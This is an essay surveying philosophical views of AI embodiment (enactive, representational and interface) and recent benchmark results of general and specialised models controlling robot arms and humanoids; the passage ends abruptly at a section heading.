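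The comparison is less damaging than it first appears. Investigators exposed Hans by hiding the sum from the observers, after which the horse tapped an arbitrary number of times. No comparable experiment shows that light means nothing to the robot. That claim rests on the theory that meaning requires a living body, which is the point in dispute.

Sharkey and Ziemke concluded that the robots of the time could have only weak embodiment in the older sense, as tools for studying animals.

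### What each stricter notion of a body excludes

"Embodied" can mean much less than "alive". Ziemke, in *Are Robots Embodied?*, distinguishes five notions.

| Notion of embodiment | What it requires | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Structural coupling | The system and its surroundings can affect each other | Almost nothing |
| Historical | Past interaction has formed the system | Systems that are purely the product of explicit design |
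| Physical | A material body | Software agents |
| Organismoid | A body with some of the form or sensorimotor capacities of an organism | Bodies without the relevant likeness, such as rocks |
| Organismic | A living, self-producing body | Robots, including humanoids |

Under the loosest notion of embodiment, a granite outcrop in Antarctica is embodied, because the wind acts on the rock and the rock diverts the wind. The outcrop still qualifies if embodiment requires a physical body, but not if it also requires sensors and motors. Historical and physical embodiment overlap, but neither includes the other. For example, a program might develop through interaction and never have a body.

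An organismoid body need not look much like an animal. Ziemke's simplest example is a wheeled robot with two microphones as far apart as a cricket's ears. The spacing reduced the processing needed to respond to particular sound frequencies, much as it does in the cricket. Bodily likeness may also affect which concepts a robot can understand. If people understand "grasping an idea" through their experience of grasping objects, a robot without a hand may be unable to understand the phrase.

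A robot arm running OpenVLA is physically embodied, and arguably historically embodied, because recorded robot episodes changed the network's weights. A humanoid running GR00T N1 is also organismoid, but neither robot is organismic. According to Ziemke, even robots with evolved bodies are not organismic, because the bodies evolved in a computer and the finished machines could no longer reorganise themselves.

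The most restrictive notion of embodiment can also be stated more modestly. In *Embodied AI as Science*, Ziemke describes it as the view that "at least some aspects of mind", such as selfhood and conscious experience, depend on a living body. This leaves open whether planning or recognising a cup also depends on one.

### Rewards that come from somebody else

On the enactive view, reinforcement learning does not give a robot something to care about, even though the robot acts and finds out whether it succeeded. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* separates an agent's ability to evaluate its own behaviour from the source of the standards it uses. In supervised learning, which includes imitating demonstrations, both the evaluation and the standards come from outside the agent. A conventional controller continually measures how far it is from a target, but somebody else has chosen the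 target. A reinforcement learning agent goes further by judging a whole course of action by its delayed consequences, but its reward function still comes from outside.

If engineers reversed the reward for a robot trained to put cups on a shelf, it would learn to leave them on the floor and be no worse off, whereas a bacterium that came to avoid everything it could eat would die. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* reports some progress in methods that reward an agent for learning to predict or control its surroundings, but concludes that no existing method derives an agent's standards from the agent's own organisation.

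The paper also criticizes robotics for often using the body mainly as an interface for carrying out policies computed in advance. It considers soft robots better because their physical structure can simplify control and shape behaviour, which agrees with Hoffmann and Patni's checklist. But that structure doesn't meet the demand for self-maintenance. A soft hand can settle around a cup by itself, but its survival doesn't depend on whether the cup breaks.

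### Is this a theory of cognition or of life?

Under the enactive criterion, a bacterium has cognition, but a robot that finds a cup, plans a route and puts the cup on a shelf does not. An obvious objection is that enactivists have defined life rather than cognition.

Paul Bourgine and John Stewart proposed separating cognition from autopoiesis, or self-production. They called a system cognitive if its sensations trigger actions that keep it within some limit of viability. Their hypothetical robot, which must keep moving around a table without falling off, is therefore cognitive even though it isn't alive. They also described a simple chemical system that is autopoietic but not cognitive, because it produces itself without sensing or acting in any meaningful way.

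Froese and Ziemke reply that an observer can choose the robot's limits at will. If the observer adds a rule that the robot must stay on one half of the table, the robot stops being cognitive when it crosses the middle, although crossing makes no difference to the robot. This reply is effective against Bourgine and Stewart's definition, but it doesn't show that cognition requires self-maintenance, because a definition could refer to how a system processes information without mentioning viability.

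Defenders of the information-processing view have taken roughly that course. Müller's *20 Years After The Embodied Mind* argues that the 1991 book made cognitivists retreat to better positions but did not refute them. Some now apply the sense-plan-act model only to conscious decisions, and some still treat thought as computation but accept that symbols may need a body to have meaning.

Enactivists also deny that knowing something is alive answers every question about its mind. *Could All Life Be Sentient?* (2025) starts from a deep continuity between life and mind but distinguishes the ability to respond to a stimulus from the ability to feel. A bacterium's response to sugar therefore doesn't by itself show that the sugar feels good to it.

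The enactive view is more convincing about goals than about thinking in general. It gives a clear reason to say shelving the cup is the owner's goal and not the robot's. But robot training changed how OpenVLA's vision encoder processes images, and the argument does not show that such a change requires a body that could die.

### Robots that look after themselves

In 2019 the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed machines with a form of homeostasis, the regulation that keeps an organism's internal conditions within survivable limits. They suggested building robots from soft materials with many sensors so that the machines could detect threats to their own bodies, and argued that such machines might develop an equivalent of feelings.

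Enactivists already have a reply, because roboticists have built simple versions of this before. Froese and Ziemke discuss a robot with two inputs that represent hunger and thirst. The inputs affect what the robot does, but its controller processes them like any other numbers, and only an observer interprets them as needs. The same objection would apply to Walter's tortoises, which responded to their battery level.

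That reply works less well when the danger is real. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* leaves open whether self-maintenance in a machine should refer to its battery, its hardware or its learned skills, and precariousness gives different results for each:

- **Battery.** A robot with an empty battery stops, but it works again after someone recharges it. A starved bacterium doesn't recover.
- **Heat and wear.** An overheated motor can burn out for good, so a robot that rests its motors is protecting its body. But it would be safest switched off, while a bacterium has to stay active to survive.
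- **Learned skills.** A network's weights remain in storage when the robot is idle, and an engineer can copy them to another machine.

A robot would come much closer to maintaining itself if its materials decayed unless it repaired them, and if it needed a working body to get the energy and parts for those repairs. Froese and Ziemke leave open whether metabolism is the only way to achieve this, and their design principles require an enactive machine to generate its own identity. Ziemke had earlier argued, more pessimistically, that nobody can put autonomy into a system from outside. Di Paolo and Thompson suggest that full autonomy may require a material system, which would exclude a simulated robot but not necessarily an artificial one.

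Few customers would want such a machine. As Froese and Ziemke observe, engineers prefer artefacts that don't fall apart when the power runs out.

### A constitutive body without a mechanism

In *The Sensation Modulating Network*, Nagarjuna and Karnam (2026) make a different criticism of embodied, embedded, enactive and extended theories of cognition. They argue that these theories treat the body as constitutive "without a mechanism", because the theories don't describe the body's structure in enough detail to explain how an agent could build a model of the world from it.

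This criticism is unfair for bacteria, since Egbert's model specifies how metabolism affects swimming. It is much fairer for tasks like the cup task. Di Paolo and Thompson say that problem solving presupposes sense-making, but their account doesn't trace the steps from regulating a metabolism to recognising a cup and planning where to put it.

Nagarjuna and Karnam propose a concrete mechanism by which a body's physics could help an agent form a model of itself. The body is made of opposed pairs, such as the muscles that bend and straighten a joint, and each half of a pair both senses and acts. Their smallest agent has three segments and two joints, and gravity and elasticity are part of how it works. In a simulation, signals from an elastic body were enough to recover exactly which parts were connected, while signals from a rigid body did no better than chance.

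They also describe a living pair as precarious "by construction", because it holds together only by counteracting disturbances, whereas an ordinary servo motor corrects towards a target set from outside. But their test bodies exist in a physics simulator, where nothing decays if the balancing stops. By Di Paolo and Thompson's standard, a model of an autonomous system is not itself autonomous.

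## The representational view: the body counts through what the agent learns about it

The representational view is less demanding than the enactive one and builds on the kind of self-model that Nagarjuna and Karnam describe. It counts an agent as embodied when the agent represents its own body and the effects of its movements, and uses those representations to perceive and act. An arm and a camera aren't enough, but the agent needn't be alive. A robot run by a foundation model could qualify, but the passive walker could not, because it represents nothing.

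### Why skilled movement needs a model of the body

The best argument for this criterion comes from human movement. Signals from the muscles and joints are ambiguous and reach the brain late, yet people move smoothly. *Embodying the Mind and Representing the Body* (Alsmith and de Vignemont, 2012) describes a well-established but still disputed explanation. On this account, the brain keeps a model of the muscles and skeleton, called a forward model. It feeds the model a copy of each outgoing motor command to compute the sensations that the movement should produce.

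Suppose a hand moves towards a cup at 1 m/s and the brain's information about the hand's position is 100 milliseconds old. The hand is then 10 cm closer to the cup than that information indicates, which is enough to knock the cup over. A forward model can correct the estimate by adding the movement the brain commanded during those 100 milliseconds. If this account is right, people need to represent their bodies to use them well.

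A forward model can also run while the body is still. Someone who learns to count on their fingers may later only twitch them, and eventually count with no visible movement, though the motor system is still active. Similarly, an agent could use the model it steers its hand with to check whether the hand would reach the upper shelf. The representational view can therefore explain how bodily skill leads to planning, which the enactive account doesn't.

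The representational view makes the body less important to the explanation, since the brain can run its model of the body without the body. Alsmith and de Vignemont call a view "weakly embodied" if it explains cognition by representations of the body without also giving the body a clear role. In the terms used here, an agent that learned its forward model by moving its own arm is strongly embodied, because the arm has lastingly shaped how it perceives and acts. If an engineer had typed in the arm's dimensions instead, the agent might move equally well, but the arm would not have shaped its perception or action in this way.

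### Thinking with the systems that move the hand

Goldman, in *The Bodily Formats Approach to Embodied Cognition*, proposes that thinking is embodied because of the format of the representations it uses. Some brain systems specialise in representing the body from the inside. They may represent its condition, such as a pain in the foot, or send commands, such as one to curl a finger. An instance of cognition is embodied, on Goldman's definition, if and only if it uses one of these bodily formats to help carry out a cognitive task, whatever the task. Representing a body, even one's own, is not enough, since a doctor thinks about other people's bodies and people can look at their own arm much as they look at a chair.

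The task can be far removed from the body because brains reuse old circuits for new purposes, according to a hypothesis of Michael Anderson's that Goldman adopts. Broca's area, for example, contributes to both language and preparing movements. In imaging experiments by Friedemann Pulvermüller and colleagues, sentences about licking, picking and kicking activated the brain areas that control the tongue, fingers and leg. In another experiment, people moved marbles up or down while recalling events from their lives. They retrieved more memories and moved the marbles faster when the movement was up for happy memories and down for unhappy ones.

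Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza object that the motor areas might become active only after a person has understood the word, as activity spreads through the brain. Goldman answers that whether motor activity supplies a word's meaning is a side issue. But the objection also affects the definition, which requires the bodily format to help with the task. Activity that starts after a person has understood "kick" doesn't help them understand it. The marble experiment is better evidence on this point, because the direction of movement affected how much people remembered.

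Goldman allows that creatures made of something other than neurons could have bodily formats, so his view does not exclude robots. A VLA's commands to its gripper even resemble the instruction to curl a finger. But in human evolution, language made use of motor systems that already existed, while RT-2 does the opposite and uses a language model's vocabulary to write down movements. To reuse a bodily format in Goldman's sense, a robot would have to draw on what it had learned about gripping when, for example, answering a verbal question about whether a wet cup is hard to hold.

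Showing that the same weights contribute to both tasks would not establish this, because in a single network the same weights may contribute to almost everything. Lawrence Shapiro has suggested a stricter condition, that the task must use the format *because* the format has the function of representing the body. Goldman thinks this might be a helpful addition.

### Gallagher's objection: the "body in the brain"

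In The Philosophers' Magazine, Gallagher calls Goldman and like-minded theorists "body snatchers" for leaving out the body beyond the brain. Gallagher's best-known counterexample is a 2011 study of judges, in which favourable rulings fell from about 65% in the early morning to nearly zero just before lunch, then returned to about 65% afterwards. Gallagher finds it hard to see how the brain could reuse a representation of hunger as a representation of a harsher sentence. Hunger seems instead to change a person's thinking in general, partly through body chemistry.

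An effect that large might have other causes, such as the order in which the judges heard the cases. But the argument doesn't depend on this study, since pain and tiredness can also affect judgements about unrelated matters. Gallagher adds that the reused circuits themselves depend on the body. The motor system evolved to control arms of a certain length, and mirror neurons, which are active both when an animal acts and when it watches another act, respond differently to actions within and beyond reach. In *Reuse and body-formatted representations in simulation theory*, Gallagher also argues that reuse may explain how neural mechanisms adapted to new tasks but doesn't explain how they work.

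Goldman accepts that what a brain state represents probably depends on what the brain interacts with, so a brain in a vat would not have the same thoughts as one in a body. One complaint is that this leaves embodied cognition without its most exciting claim. Goldman replies that "excitement isn't everything, especially in science".

Gallagher's objection is convincing about people, but a VLA has no hormones that alter the whole network when the battery runs low. Its body affects the running network almost entirely through numbers at the input, such as pixel values and joint angles. An overheated processor that slows down may be the nearest thing to fatigue. Such a body can shape cognition only through what the network has learned. Gallagher could reasonably conclude that these robots are poorly embodied, while someone who holds the representational view would want to find out what they have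 learned.

### What a camera on the wrist can teach

A robot could learn how its own movements change what it sees. O'Regan and Noë (2001), in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, call such regularities *sensorimotor contingencies* and describe vision as a way of exploring the world that depends on knowing them. They imagine engineers steering an underwater vessel when a monster scrambles the cables. By pressing buttons and watching what changes, the engineers can gradually work out which signals come from the cameras and which from the arms. O'Regan and Noë think the brain is in a similar position, since nothing about a nerve signal in itself marks it as visual. In their view, vision differs from the other senses in how its signals change with movement. The image expands when the body moves forward and goes blank during a blink, whereas sound does neither.

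For a robot with a camera on its wrist, some of these laws are easy to write down. In a simple camera, a point at sideways position X and distance Z appears at x = fX/Z, where f is the focal length in pixels. If the wrist moves sideways by a distance t, the point shifts across the image by ft/Z in the opposite direction. Suppose f is 600 pixels, a cup 8 cm wide stands 60 cm in front of the camera, and the wall behind it is 3 m away.

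| Movement of the wrist | Cup | Wall | Gripper fingers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cm to the right | shifts 30 pixels left | shifts 6 pixels left | stay still |
| turns 5° to the right | shifts about 52 pixels left | shifts about 52 pixels left | stay still |
| 20 cm forward | grows from 80 to 120 pixels wide | expands by about 7% | stay still |

An agent that has learned these laws can predict the next image before it moves. It can also measure distance with a single camera, by comparing its own movement with the resulting change in the image. If the cup shifts by 30 pixels when the wrist moves 3 cm, the cup must be 600 × 3/30 = 60 cm away.

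The agent can also learn from predictions that fail. Suppose it knows the distance, and the cup shifts by 45 pixels instead of 30 while the wall shifts by 6 as expected. The cup has moved about 1.5 cm to the left, perhaps because somebody pushed it. If the cup and the wall both shift by 52 pixels more than predicted, something has probably knocked the wrist. If the wrist moves and the cup now stays in the same place in the image, as the fingers do, the gripper is holding it.

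O'Regan and Noë explain the perception of shape in the same way. The round rim of a cup looks like an ellipse from most angles. From 30 degrees above the horizontal, it appears about half as tall as it is wide, and from directly overhead it appears circular. They suggest that seeing the rim as round consists in knowing how its image would change with movement.

These laws depend on the body. If the camera were above the shelf instead of on the wrist, moving the wrist would make the gripper shift in the image and leave the cup where it was. If the camera stayed on the wrist but had a focal length of 900 pixels, the cup would shift by 45 pixels instead of 30.

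O'Regan and Noë, however, don't fit neatly into a representational view. They deny that activating an internal picture produces the experience of seeing and, like Brooks, say the outside world serves as its own representation. Goldman notes that Noë's later work sometimes describes perception as skilful bodily activity and sometimes as having sensorimotor knowledge. If perception is the activity, a robot has to explore in order to see, but a learned model of the sensorimotor contingencies may be enough if perception is the knowledge.

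### The embodiment indicator of Butlin, Long and colleagues

In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues used the idea of a learned model as a criterion for assessing consciousness in AI systems. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), they derived 14 indicators from scientific theories and concluded that no AI system of the time was conscious, though they saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that satisfied the indicators. A system meets their embodiment indicator if it models how its outputs affect its inputs, including some systematic effects, and uses the model in perception or control. Meeting it would be some evidence of consciousness, but people who have no view about consciousness can also use the indicator as a test of embodiment.

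How an agent uses its model matters. An embodied agent uses its model to distinguish the changes it causes from those it doesn't, as in the example of the pushed cup, or to correct a movement while making it. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best human Go players, also had a model of how moves change the board, but it used the model to plan.

The indicator doesn't require a physical body, so a program that controls a virtual avatar can qualify. Butlin, Long and colleagues adopted the working hypothesis that consciousness depends on performing the right computations. A system could in principle perform the same computations whether or not its outputs affected its inputs, so they defined embodiment by what the system models. They left out self-maintenance, partly because defining it in purely computational terms would go against the spirit of the theories that emphasise it.

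They then looked closely at three systems:

- **PaLM-E** was a language model that accepted images and made plans for a robot, which a separate policy carried out. The whole system looked embodied, but its parts had learned separately, by predicting text and by imitating human operators. Neither part had experienced the effects of its own outputs during training, so it is hard to see how the system could have learned to model them. The policy was the best candidate because it received some earlier observations. If it was pushing a block east and the block went north, it might notice and correct the push. But it could only compare observations with one another, and not with the actions that had led to them.
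- **A virtual rodent** had a simulated body with 38 degrees of freedom and learned four tasks by reinforcement learning, using vision and proprioception. Its network had a memory, so it could in principle form expectations from its own past behaviour. Nothing in its surroundings changed independently, however, and it may have managed with a repertoire of standard movements such as running and rearing.
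- **AdA**, from DeepMind, controlled a much simpler avatar in a 3D world. Its inputs included its own past actions and rewards, its training required it to make predictions, and some of its tasks involved another agent. Butlin, Long and colleagues thought it might be the likeliest of the three to be embodied.

The only system with a physical robot therefore had arguably the weakest case. This follows from a reasonable distinction between having a body and knowing what the body does, though a roboticist in Brooks's tradition might see it as a reason to reject the indicator. The verdicts are tentative because they rest on how each system was built and trained, and nobody had looked inside the networks for a model of the body. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes these systems as weak or uncertain candidates for the full embodiment found in animals.

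A VLA could meet this criterion, but it would need some way to relate its past commands to what happened next, such as a memory of both, and training that rewarded it for using the connection. A policy that sees only the present image can still react when a grasp fails, but it can't tell whether it moved the cup or somebody else did.

### Information from inside the body

Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, argue that even a robot with a good model of its movements would lack half of what embodiment involves. They distinguish *external* embodiment, interaction with the world, from *internal* embodiment, the continuous modelling of the agent's own internal state. In people, internal embodiment includes homeostasis and sensing hunger and temperature. Kadambi and colleagues say models trained on text and images have no built-in body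 model or internal feedback. These models also learn mostly from fixed datasets, whereas people keep adjusting their actions as feedback arrives.

Their evidence includes displays in which about a dozen dots mark the joints of a human body. People recognise the figure at once, but Gemini 2.0 identified one such display as a constellation. Later versions did much better with upright figures, but in October 2025 GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed when the figure was rotated by 20 degrees.

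This is weak evidence that the models fail because they lack bodies. Later versions improved without bodies, and the results are more than a year old. The list of missing parts is more useful, although robots already have some of them. Joint and force sensors measure a robot's own state, and Kadambi and colleagues call such sensors a partial bridge between external and internal embodiment. They would add variables such as energy and thermal stress, which would change over time and affect what the agent finds rewarding. They propose testing whether an agent will rest or look for "food" when this conflicts with its assigned task. On the representational view, a robot that slows down because it predicts that its wrist motor will overheat is using knowledge of its own body.

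### Does it matter that language came first?

Such a robot would still have learned about cups from the web before it ever touched one. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) considers this a basic flaw. Bakshi grants that VLAs such as OpenVLA and π0 are an advance because they learn from real robot movements. But the concepts they use to interpret an instruction, such as "cup", "left of" and "gently", still come largely from text and captioned pictures. Children handle objects before they can talk about them, and according to the theories Bakshi relies on, this early experience forms their concepts. A VLA gets its concepts from language and learns to control a body afterwards, which Bakshi calls a "developmental inversion".

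Suppose two networks ended up with the same weights, though one learned from text and then from a robot, and the other learned in the opposite order. They would respond identically to every cup and every sentence. On the representational view they would be equally embodied, because they would represent the same things and use those representations in the same way. Bakshi shows that a VLA learns in a different order from a child, but not that it must end up with different representations. The paper also includes a requirement on its list only if any general intelligence would need it, and the order in which children learn may be particular to humans.

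People sometimes learn in an unusual order too. O'Regan and Noë mention patients who were born blind and gained their sight after they had learned to speak. One was surprised that a round coin became elliptical when it turned, and a boy of 13 or 14 couldn't understand how his father's large face fitted into a locket. They knew the words before the visual laws, but it would be strange to say that their sight could therefore never be properly embodied. The comparison is limited because these patients had touched coins and faces all their lives, and a language model has no experience of touch.

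In practice, training in a different order is unlikely to produce an identical network, and the objection is stronger as a prediction about the resulting network. A network that already has a usable concept of "gently" from text may attach a motor routine to it without changing the concept. Bakshi concludes that bodily experience provides some cognitive structures that linguistic training alone can't, but that the evidence doesn't show that general intelligence is impossible without a body.

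Researchers can test the prediction by comparing a model before and after robot training. If months of handling fragile cups change what it describes as gentle, even in a conversation with no robot attached, learning language first did not prevent the body from shaping the concept. If its descriptions stay the same and only its grip improves, Bakshi is probably right about that model.

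## The interface view: the body can be replaced without changing the mind

Bakshi's objection assumes that experience with a body gives a mind something it can't get any other way. Supporters of the interface view deny this. They think a robot's intelligence is in its model, and that the body is a means of input and output that engineers can replace without changing the mind. The view rests on an old philosophical argument, but since September 2026 it has also had much better evidence, because some general-purpose models now outperform most models built specially for robots.

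### Different material, different body

Functionalists define a mental state by what causes it and what it causes. Wanting tea, for instance, is the state that thirst tends to produce and that sends a person to the kitchen if they believe the kettle is there. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam supported this theory with the argument from *multiple realisability*. An octopus and a human have very different nervous systems, but both can presumably feel pain, so pain can't be identical to one particular kind of brain activity. They must share something more abstract, a pattern of causes and effects. A machine with the same pattern would be in the same state, whatever it was made of.

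This argument is about what a mind consists of, but the interface view also needs a claim about what a mind is connected to. If only the pattern matters, it shouldn't matter whether a moving wrist camera or a pair of fixed cameras supplies the information that a cup is 60 cm away, or whether two fingers or five pick it up. With a new camera that has a longer focal length, the cup shifts farther across the image when the wrist moves, but a supporter of the interface view can treat the focal length as a setting to update and leave everything the agent knows about cups unchanged.

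The further step is weaker, because multiple realisability shows at most that no *particular* body is necessary. The body a robot does have may still be part of the pattern. When a gripper made from a bag of coffee grounds settles around an egg, it does a job that another robot would do by calculating contact points. A functionalist who counts the calculation as part of that robot's intelligence has some reason to count the grains as part of the intelligence of the robot with the gripper. In a stiff arm run by a large model, though, the model does nearly all such jobs by calculation. Hoffmann and Patni consider that a design fault, but on the interface view the intelligence is simply in the model.

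### Sloman on the embodiment tautology

Aaron Sloman attacked the opposing view more directly in *Some Requirements for Human-like Robots* (2009), arguing that an over-emphasis on embodiment had held up progress. He considers it a tautology that a robot that perceives and acts in the world must have a body, but objects that people often combine this with false premises. One is that intelligence, or at least human intelligence, requires a particular type of body. Others are that all cognition is concerned with sensorimotor interactions, and that all cognition takes place in dynamical systems closely coupled to sensors and motors.

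The word "all" makes the last two premises easy to refute. Someone lying in bed working out how many cups to set out for eight guests if three bring their own isn't controlling any movement. But few of the views described so far need premises this strong. Di Paolo and Thompson come closest, and even they hold that abstract thought presupposes sense-making, not that it is about movement. Sloman's charge is strongest against the inference from "robots need bodies" to "this robot needs a body more like ours".

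Sloman thought an agent's surroundings mattered. In the paper, he called for more study of the abstract features of the environment that an animal or robot has to learn about, extending the work of the psychologist J. J. Gibson. For example, a cup holds tea only while it is upright, whether a hand, a gripper or a tentacle lifts it. He also thought some of these problems were too hard to study with physical robots, because researchers had to solve too many others at the same time.

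### A plush penguin and a beach ball

If the interface view is right, a capable model should be able to use a body it has never had before. *Embodied GPT-5.1* (Spinelli and Martins, 2026) tested this with a small two-wheeled robot. After each movement, the robot sent a picture to OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which replied with one command, either to drive forwards or backwards for a number of seconds or to turn by a number of degrees. The model could refer to all earlier pictures and its own written reasoning. It found and touched a plush penguin in four of five trials. In the fifth, the robot got stuck against a table leg, which it had no touch sensor to detect. When the task was to knock the penguin over, the model succeeded in two of five trials, reached the penguin without toppling it in one, and never found it in the other two.

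In one run the penguin was slightly to the left, and GPT-5.1 ordered a 60 cm advance that took it out of the camera's view. To illustrate with invented distances, a penguin 80 cm ahead and 20 cm to the left is 14 degrees off centre. After the advance it is 20 cm ahead and still 20 cm to the left, which is 45 degrees off centre and outside the view of a camera that sees 35 degrees to each side. The model inferred that the penguin must now be to the left, turned 25 degrees that way and found it.

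This is a sensorimotor contingency of the kind O'Regan and Noë describe, and the model used it without having learned it from this robot. Spinelli and Martins conclude that their results challenge the belief that such abilities require a body. Their evidence is weak, since they ran only ten trials with one model, and they assume rather than show that GPT-5.1 had no embodied training. Later in the same run, the model set off towards a different penguin in the background. Still, it had some grasp of how its movements changed its view, which is roughly what the representational view requires. Because the robot played no part in forming that grasp, GPT-5.1 was only weakly embodied in this respect.

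In Anthropic's Project Fetch in August 2025, two teams of employees without robotics expertise programmed a four-legged robot to retrieve a beach ball, one team with help from Claude and one without. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, then gave most of the tasks to Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands, and the model did the rest. On the four of these tasks that both teams had finished, Opus 4.7 took 9 minutes and 35 seconds, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without it.

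It then failed to fetch the ball. It could get the robot behind the ball and knock the ball towards the starting point, but couldn't control it well enough to bring it all the way back. The human teams' programs had also failed at this, although people steering the robot by hand learned to nudge the ball back.

The tasks that went well included connecting to the camera and the lidar (a laser distance sensor) and writing a program to detect the ball. This success gives the interface view some support, because it shows that a model can work out an unfamiliar robot's inputs and outputs very quickly. The tasks provide little evidence about skilled movement, since none of them involved low-level control, as Ilie and colleagues point out.

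### Forty-two tasks for two arms

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, with 42 simulated tasks for a pair of robot arms and 50 attempts at each task. It provides 100 demonstrations for each of 34 tasks. The other eight, called "open" tasks, have no demonstrations and require using familiar skills to reach unfamiliar goals. The overall result is the average of the success rates in five groups of tasks.

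In September 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues let general models choose target positions for the grippers in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*. Ordinary planning software turned the targets into joint movements, without a learned policy. GPT-6 Astra beat all 40 specialised policies on the public leaderboard. Two months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 64.9%, up from its predecessor's 27.6%, according to DoNews' *“话痨”Fable 5.2*. The comparison in 易 (2026), *刚被判“死刑”的具身模型，被谷歌救了？*, puts Astra at 29.8%, higher than Zhang and colleagues found, presumably because the set-ups differed.

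| System | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Expert human operators | people using virtual-reality controls | 76.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | general model | 64.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | general model | 22.5% or 29.8% |
| Fable 5.2's predecessor | general model | 27.6% |
| DM0.5 | best specialised policy in September 2026 | 19.3% |
| Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA | best specialised policy in July 2026 | 8.8% |
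| π0.5 | VLA | 6.9% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | VLA | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | general model | 0.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | VLA | 0.02% |

The specialised policies had learned from the demonstrations, whereas Zhang and colleagues gave the general models a written description of each task and its scoring stages. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports 81.9% for Astra when it could consult notes made from the demonstrations and take up to ten times the normal number of steps. The extra steps roughly tripled its success rate, so many of its failures within the normal limit were attempts it could have completed with more time.

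The average also hides a lopsided profile. These are the success rates by group, with Astra's taken from Zhang and colleagues.

| Group of tasks | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | Human operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation (changed rooms, lighting, clutter) | 30.5% | 11.0% | 87.8% |
| Open (unfamiliar goals) | 31.0% | 2.1% | 79.8% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 74.3% |
| Long sequences | 8.3% | 19.5% | 74.3% |
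| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 64.0% |

Astra, at least, could identify the right action without being able to carry it out. In a task based on mahjong, it could pick out the tile that matched its opponent's play, but it never completed the task in 50 attempts. The best specialised policy completed it 90% of the time. Astra had a 40% success rate at arranging blocks to solve an equation, compared with zero for the specialised policies.

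### What the general models may already have learned about robots

The RoboDojo results support the interface view only if the general models didn't learn their skill from robot recordings. A model trained on many such recordings would be closer to a VLA than the label "general" implies.

Anthropic's statements about robotics training concern models earlier than Fable 5.2. Ilie and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that the progress in Project Fetch did not come from a concerted effort to improve robotics. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) refers to "a general-purpose chat model with no robotics training". Zhang and colleagues establish only that they did no robot-specific training of GPT-6 Astra themselves. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how Astra's 3D models of a house and a car transmission showed a jump in spatial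 reasoning, which made people wonder whether it could run robots. The week after Astra's release, an OpenAI employee had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm.

That story is consistent with robot skill being a by-product of something more general. But GPT-5.5 scored 0.9% on RoboDojo with the same controls as Astra, and the test scores don't show whether such a large jump came from spatial reasoning, robot data or both.

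### A humanoid that starts with a page of notes

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduced a benchmark that comes closer to giving a model a new body and letting it practise. AA-Robotics-Sim, released in November 2026, simulates a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model gets five practice episodes in different scenes. It is then tested in ten new scenes with a different room, lighting and layout, keeping only the files it wrote during practice, such as notes and code. Each test starts from a fresh copy of those files, so nothing carries over between tests.

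GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71.0 points out of 100, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 57.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 53.7. These scores include credit for partial progress. Astra completed 61 of its 100 episodes and averaged about 26 points on the others. Fable 5.2 completed 43 and Sol completed 41.

Performance varied widely between tasks. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode without disturbing a package. Most models played the whole melody on a toy piano in most episodes, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all of them. It was also perfect at adding a number on an abacus and at fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. But only five dishes ended up in the rack across 90 dishwasher episodes, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

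### Contact, force and soft objects

Doing laundry requires handling soft material, and loading a dish into a crowded rack requires keeping hold of it. Other tests show similar weaknesses. On real robots, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* found that Astra did well at picking things up from a table but struggled with soft objects and precise contact. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) reports that Astra had trouble coordinating several fingers around an object in the hand. In a small pilot study, *VICTR* (2026) found that Astra planned capably but was limited by physical execution. On RoboDojo, Astra never succeeded at inserting tubes into narrow holes, while DM0.5 succeeded 59% of the time.

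People who stress embodiment would expect these failures, because text and pictures contain little information about how a cup feels when it starts to slip. But the failures may also be partly due to missing sensor data. Zhang and colleagues gave Astra pictures and the positions of the arms, with no touch readings and no direct measurement of depth, so it couldn't have felt a tube catch on the edge of a hole. They say their results don't separate a lack of physical knowledge from limits in perception or the controls.

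Other failures had little to do with touch. Astra knocked over a tower while reaching for the next block and mistimed a grasp on a moving object. Berman and colleagues found that a cursor that gave the distance to whatever it pointed at raised one Claude model's success rate with a robot arm from 6% to 32%. The cursor gave the model better information about where things were, but none about contact.

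Contact failures are also becoming less common quickly. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 量子位, reports a test of 16 tasks on real two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, against 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It was the first model in the test to tie a knot or unfold a T-shirt; all 143 earlier attempts at the T-shirt had failed. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), which uses the company's own index of robot policies, found no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August 2026. The leading policy's odds of success then rose 21-fold in three months, which is equivalent to a success rate rising from, for example, 5% to about 53%.

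Supporters of the interface view therefore shouldn't rely on the claim that physical contact is easy, and critics would be unwise to assume that general models can't learn to handle soft things.

### How much the supplied controllers do

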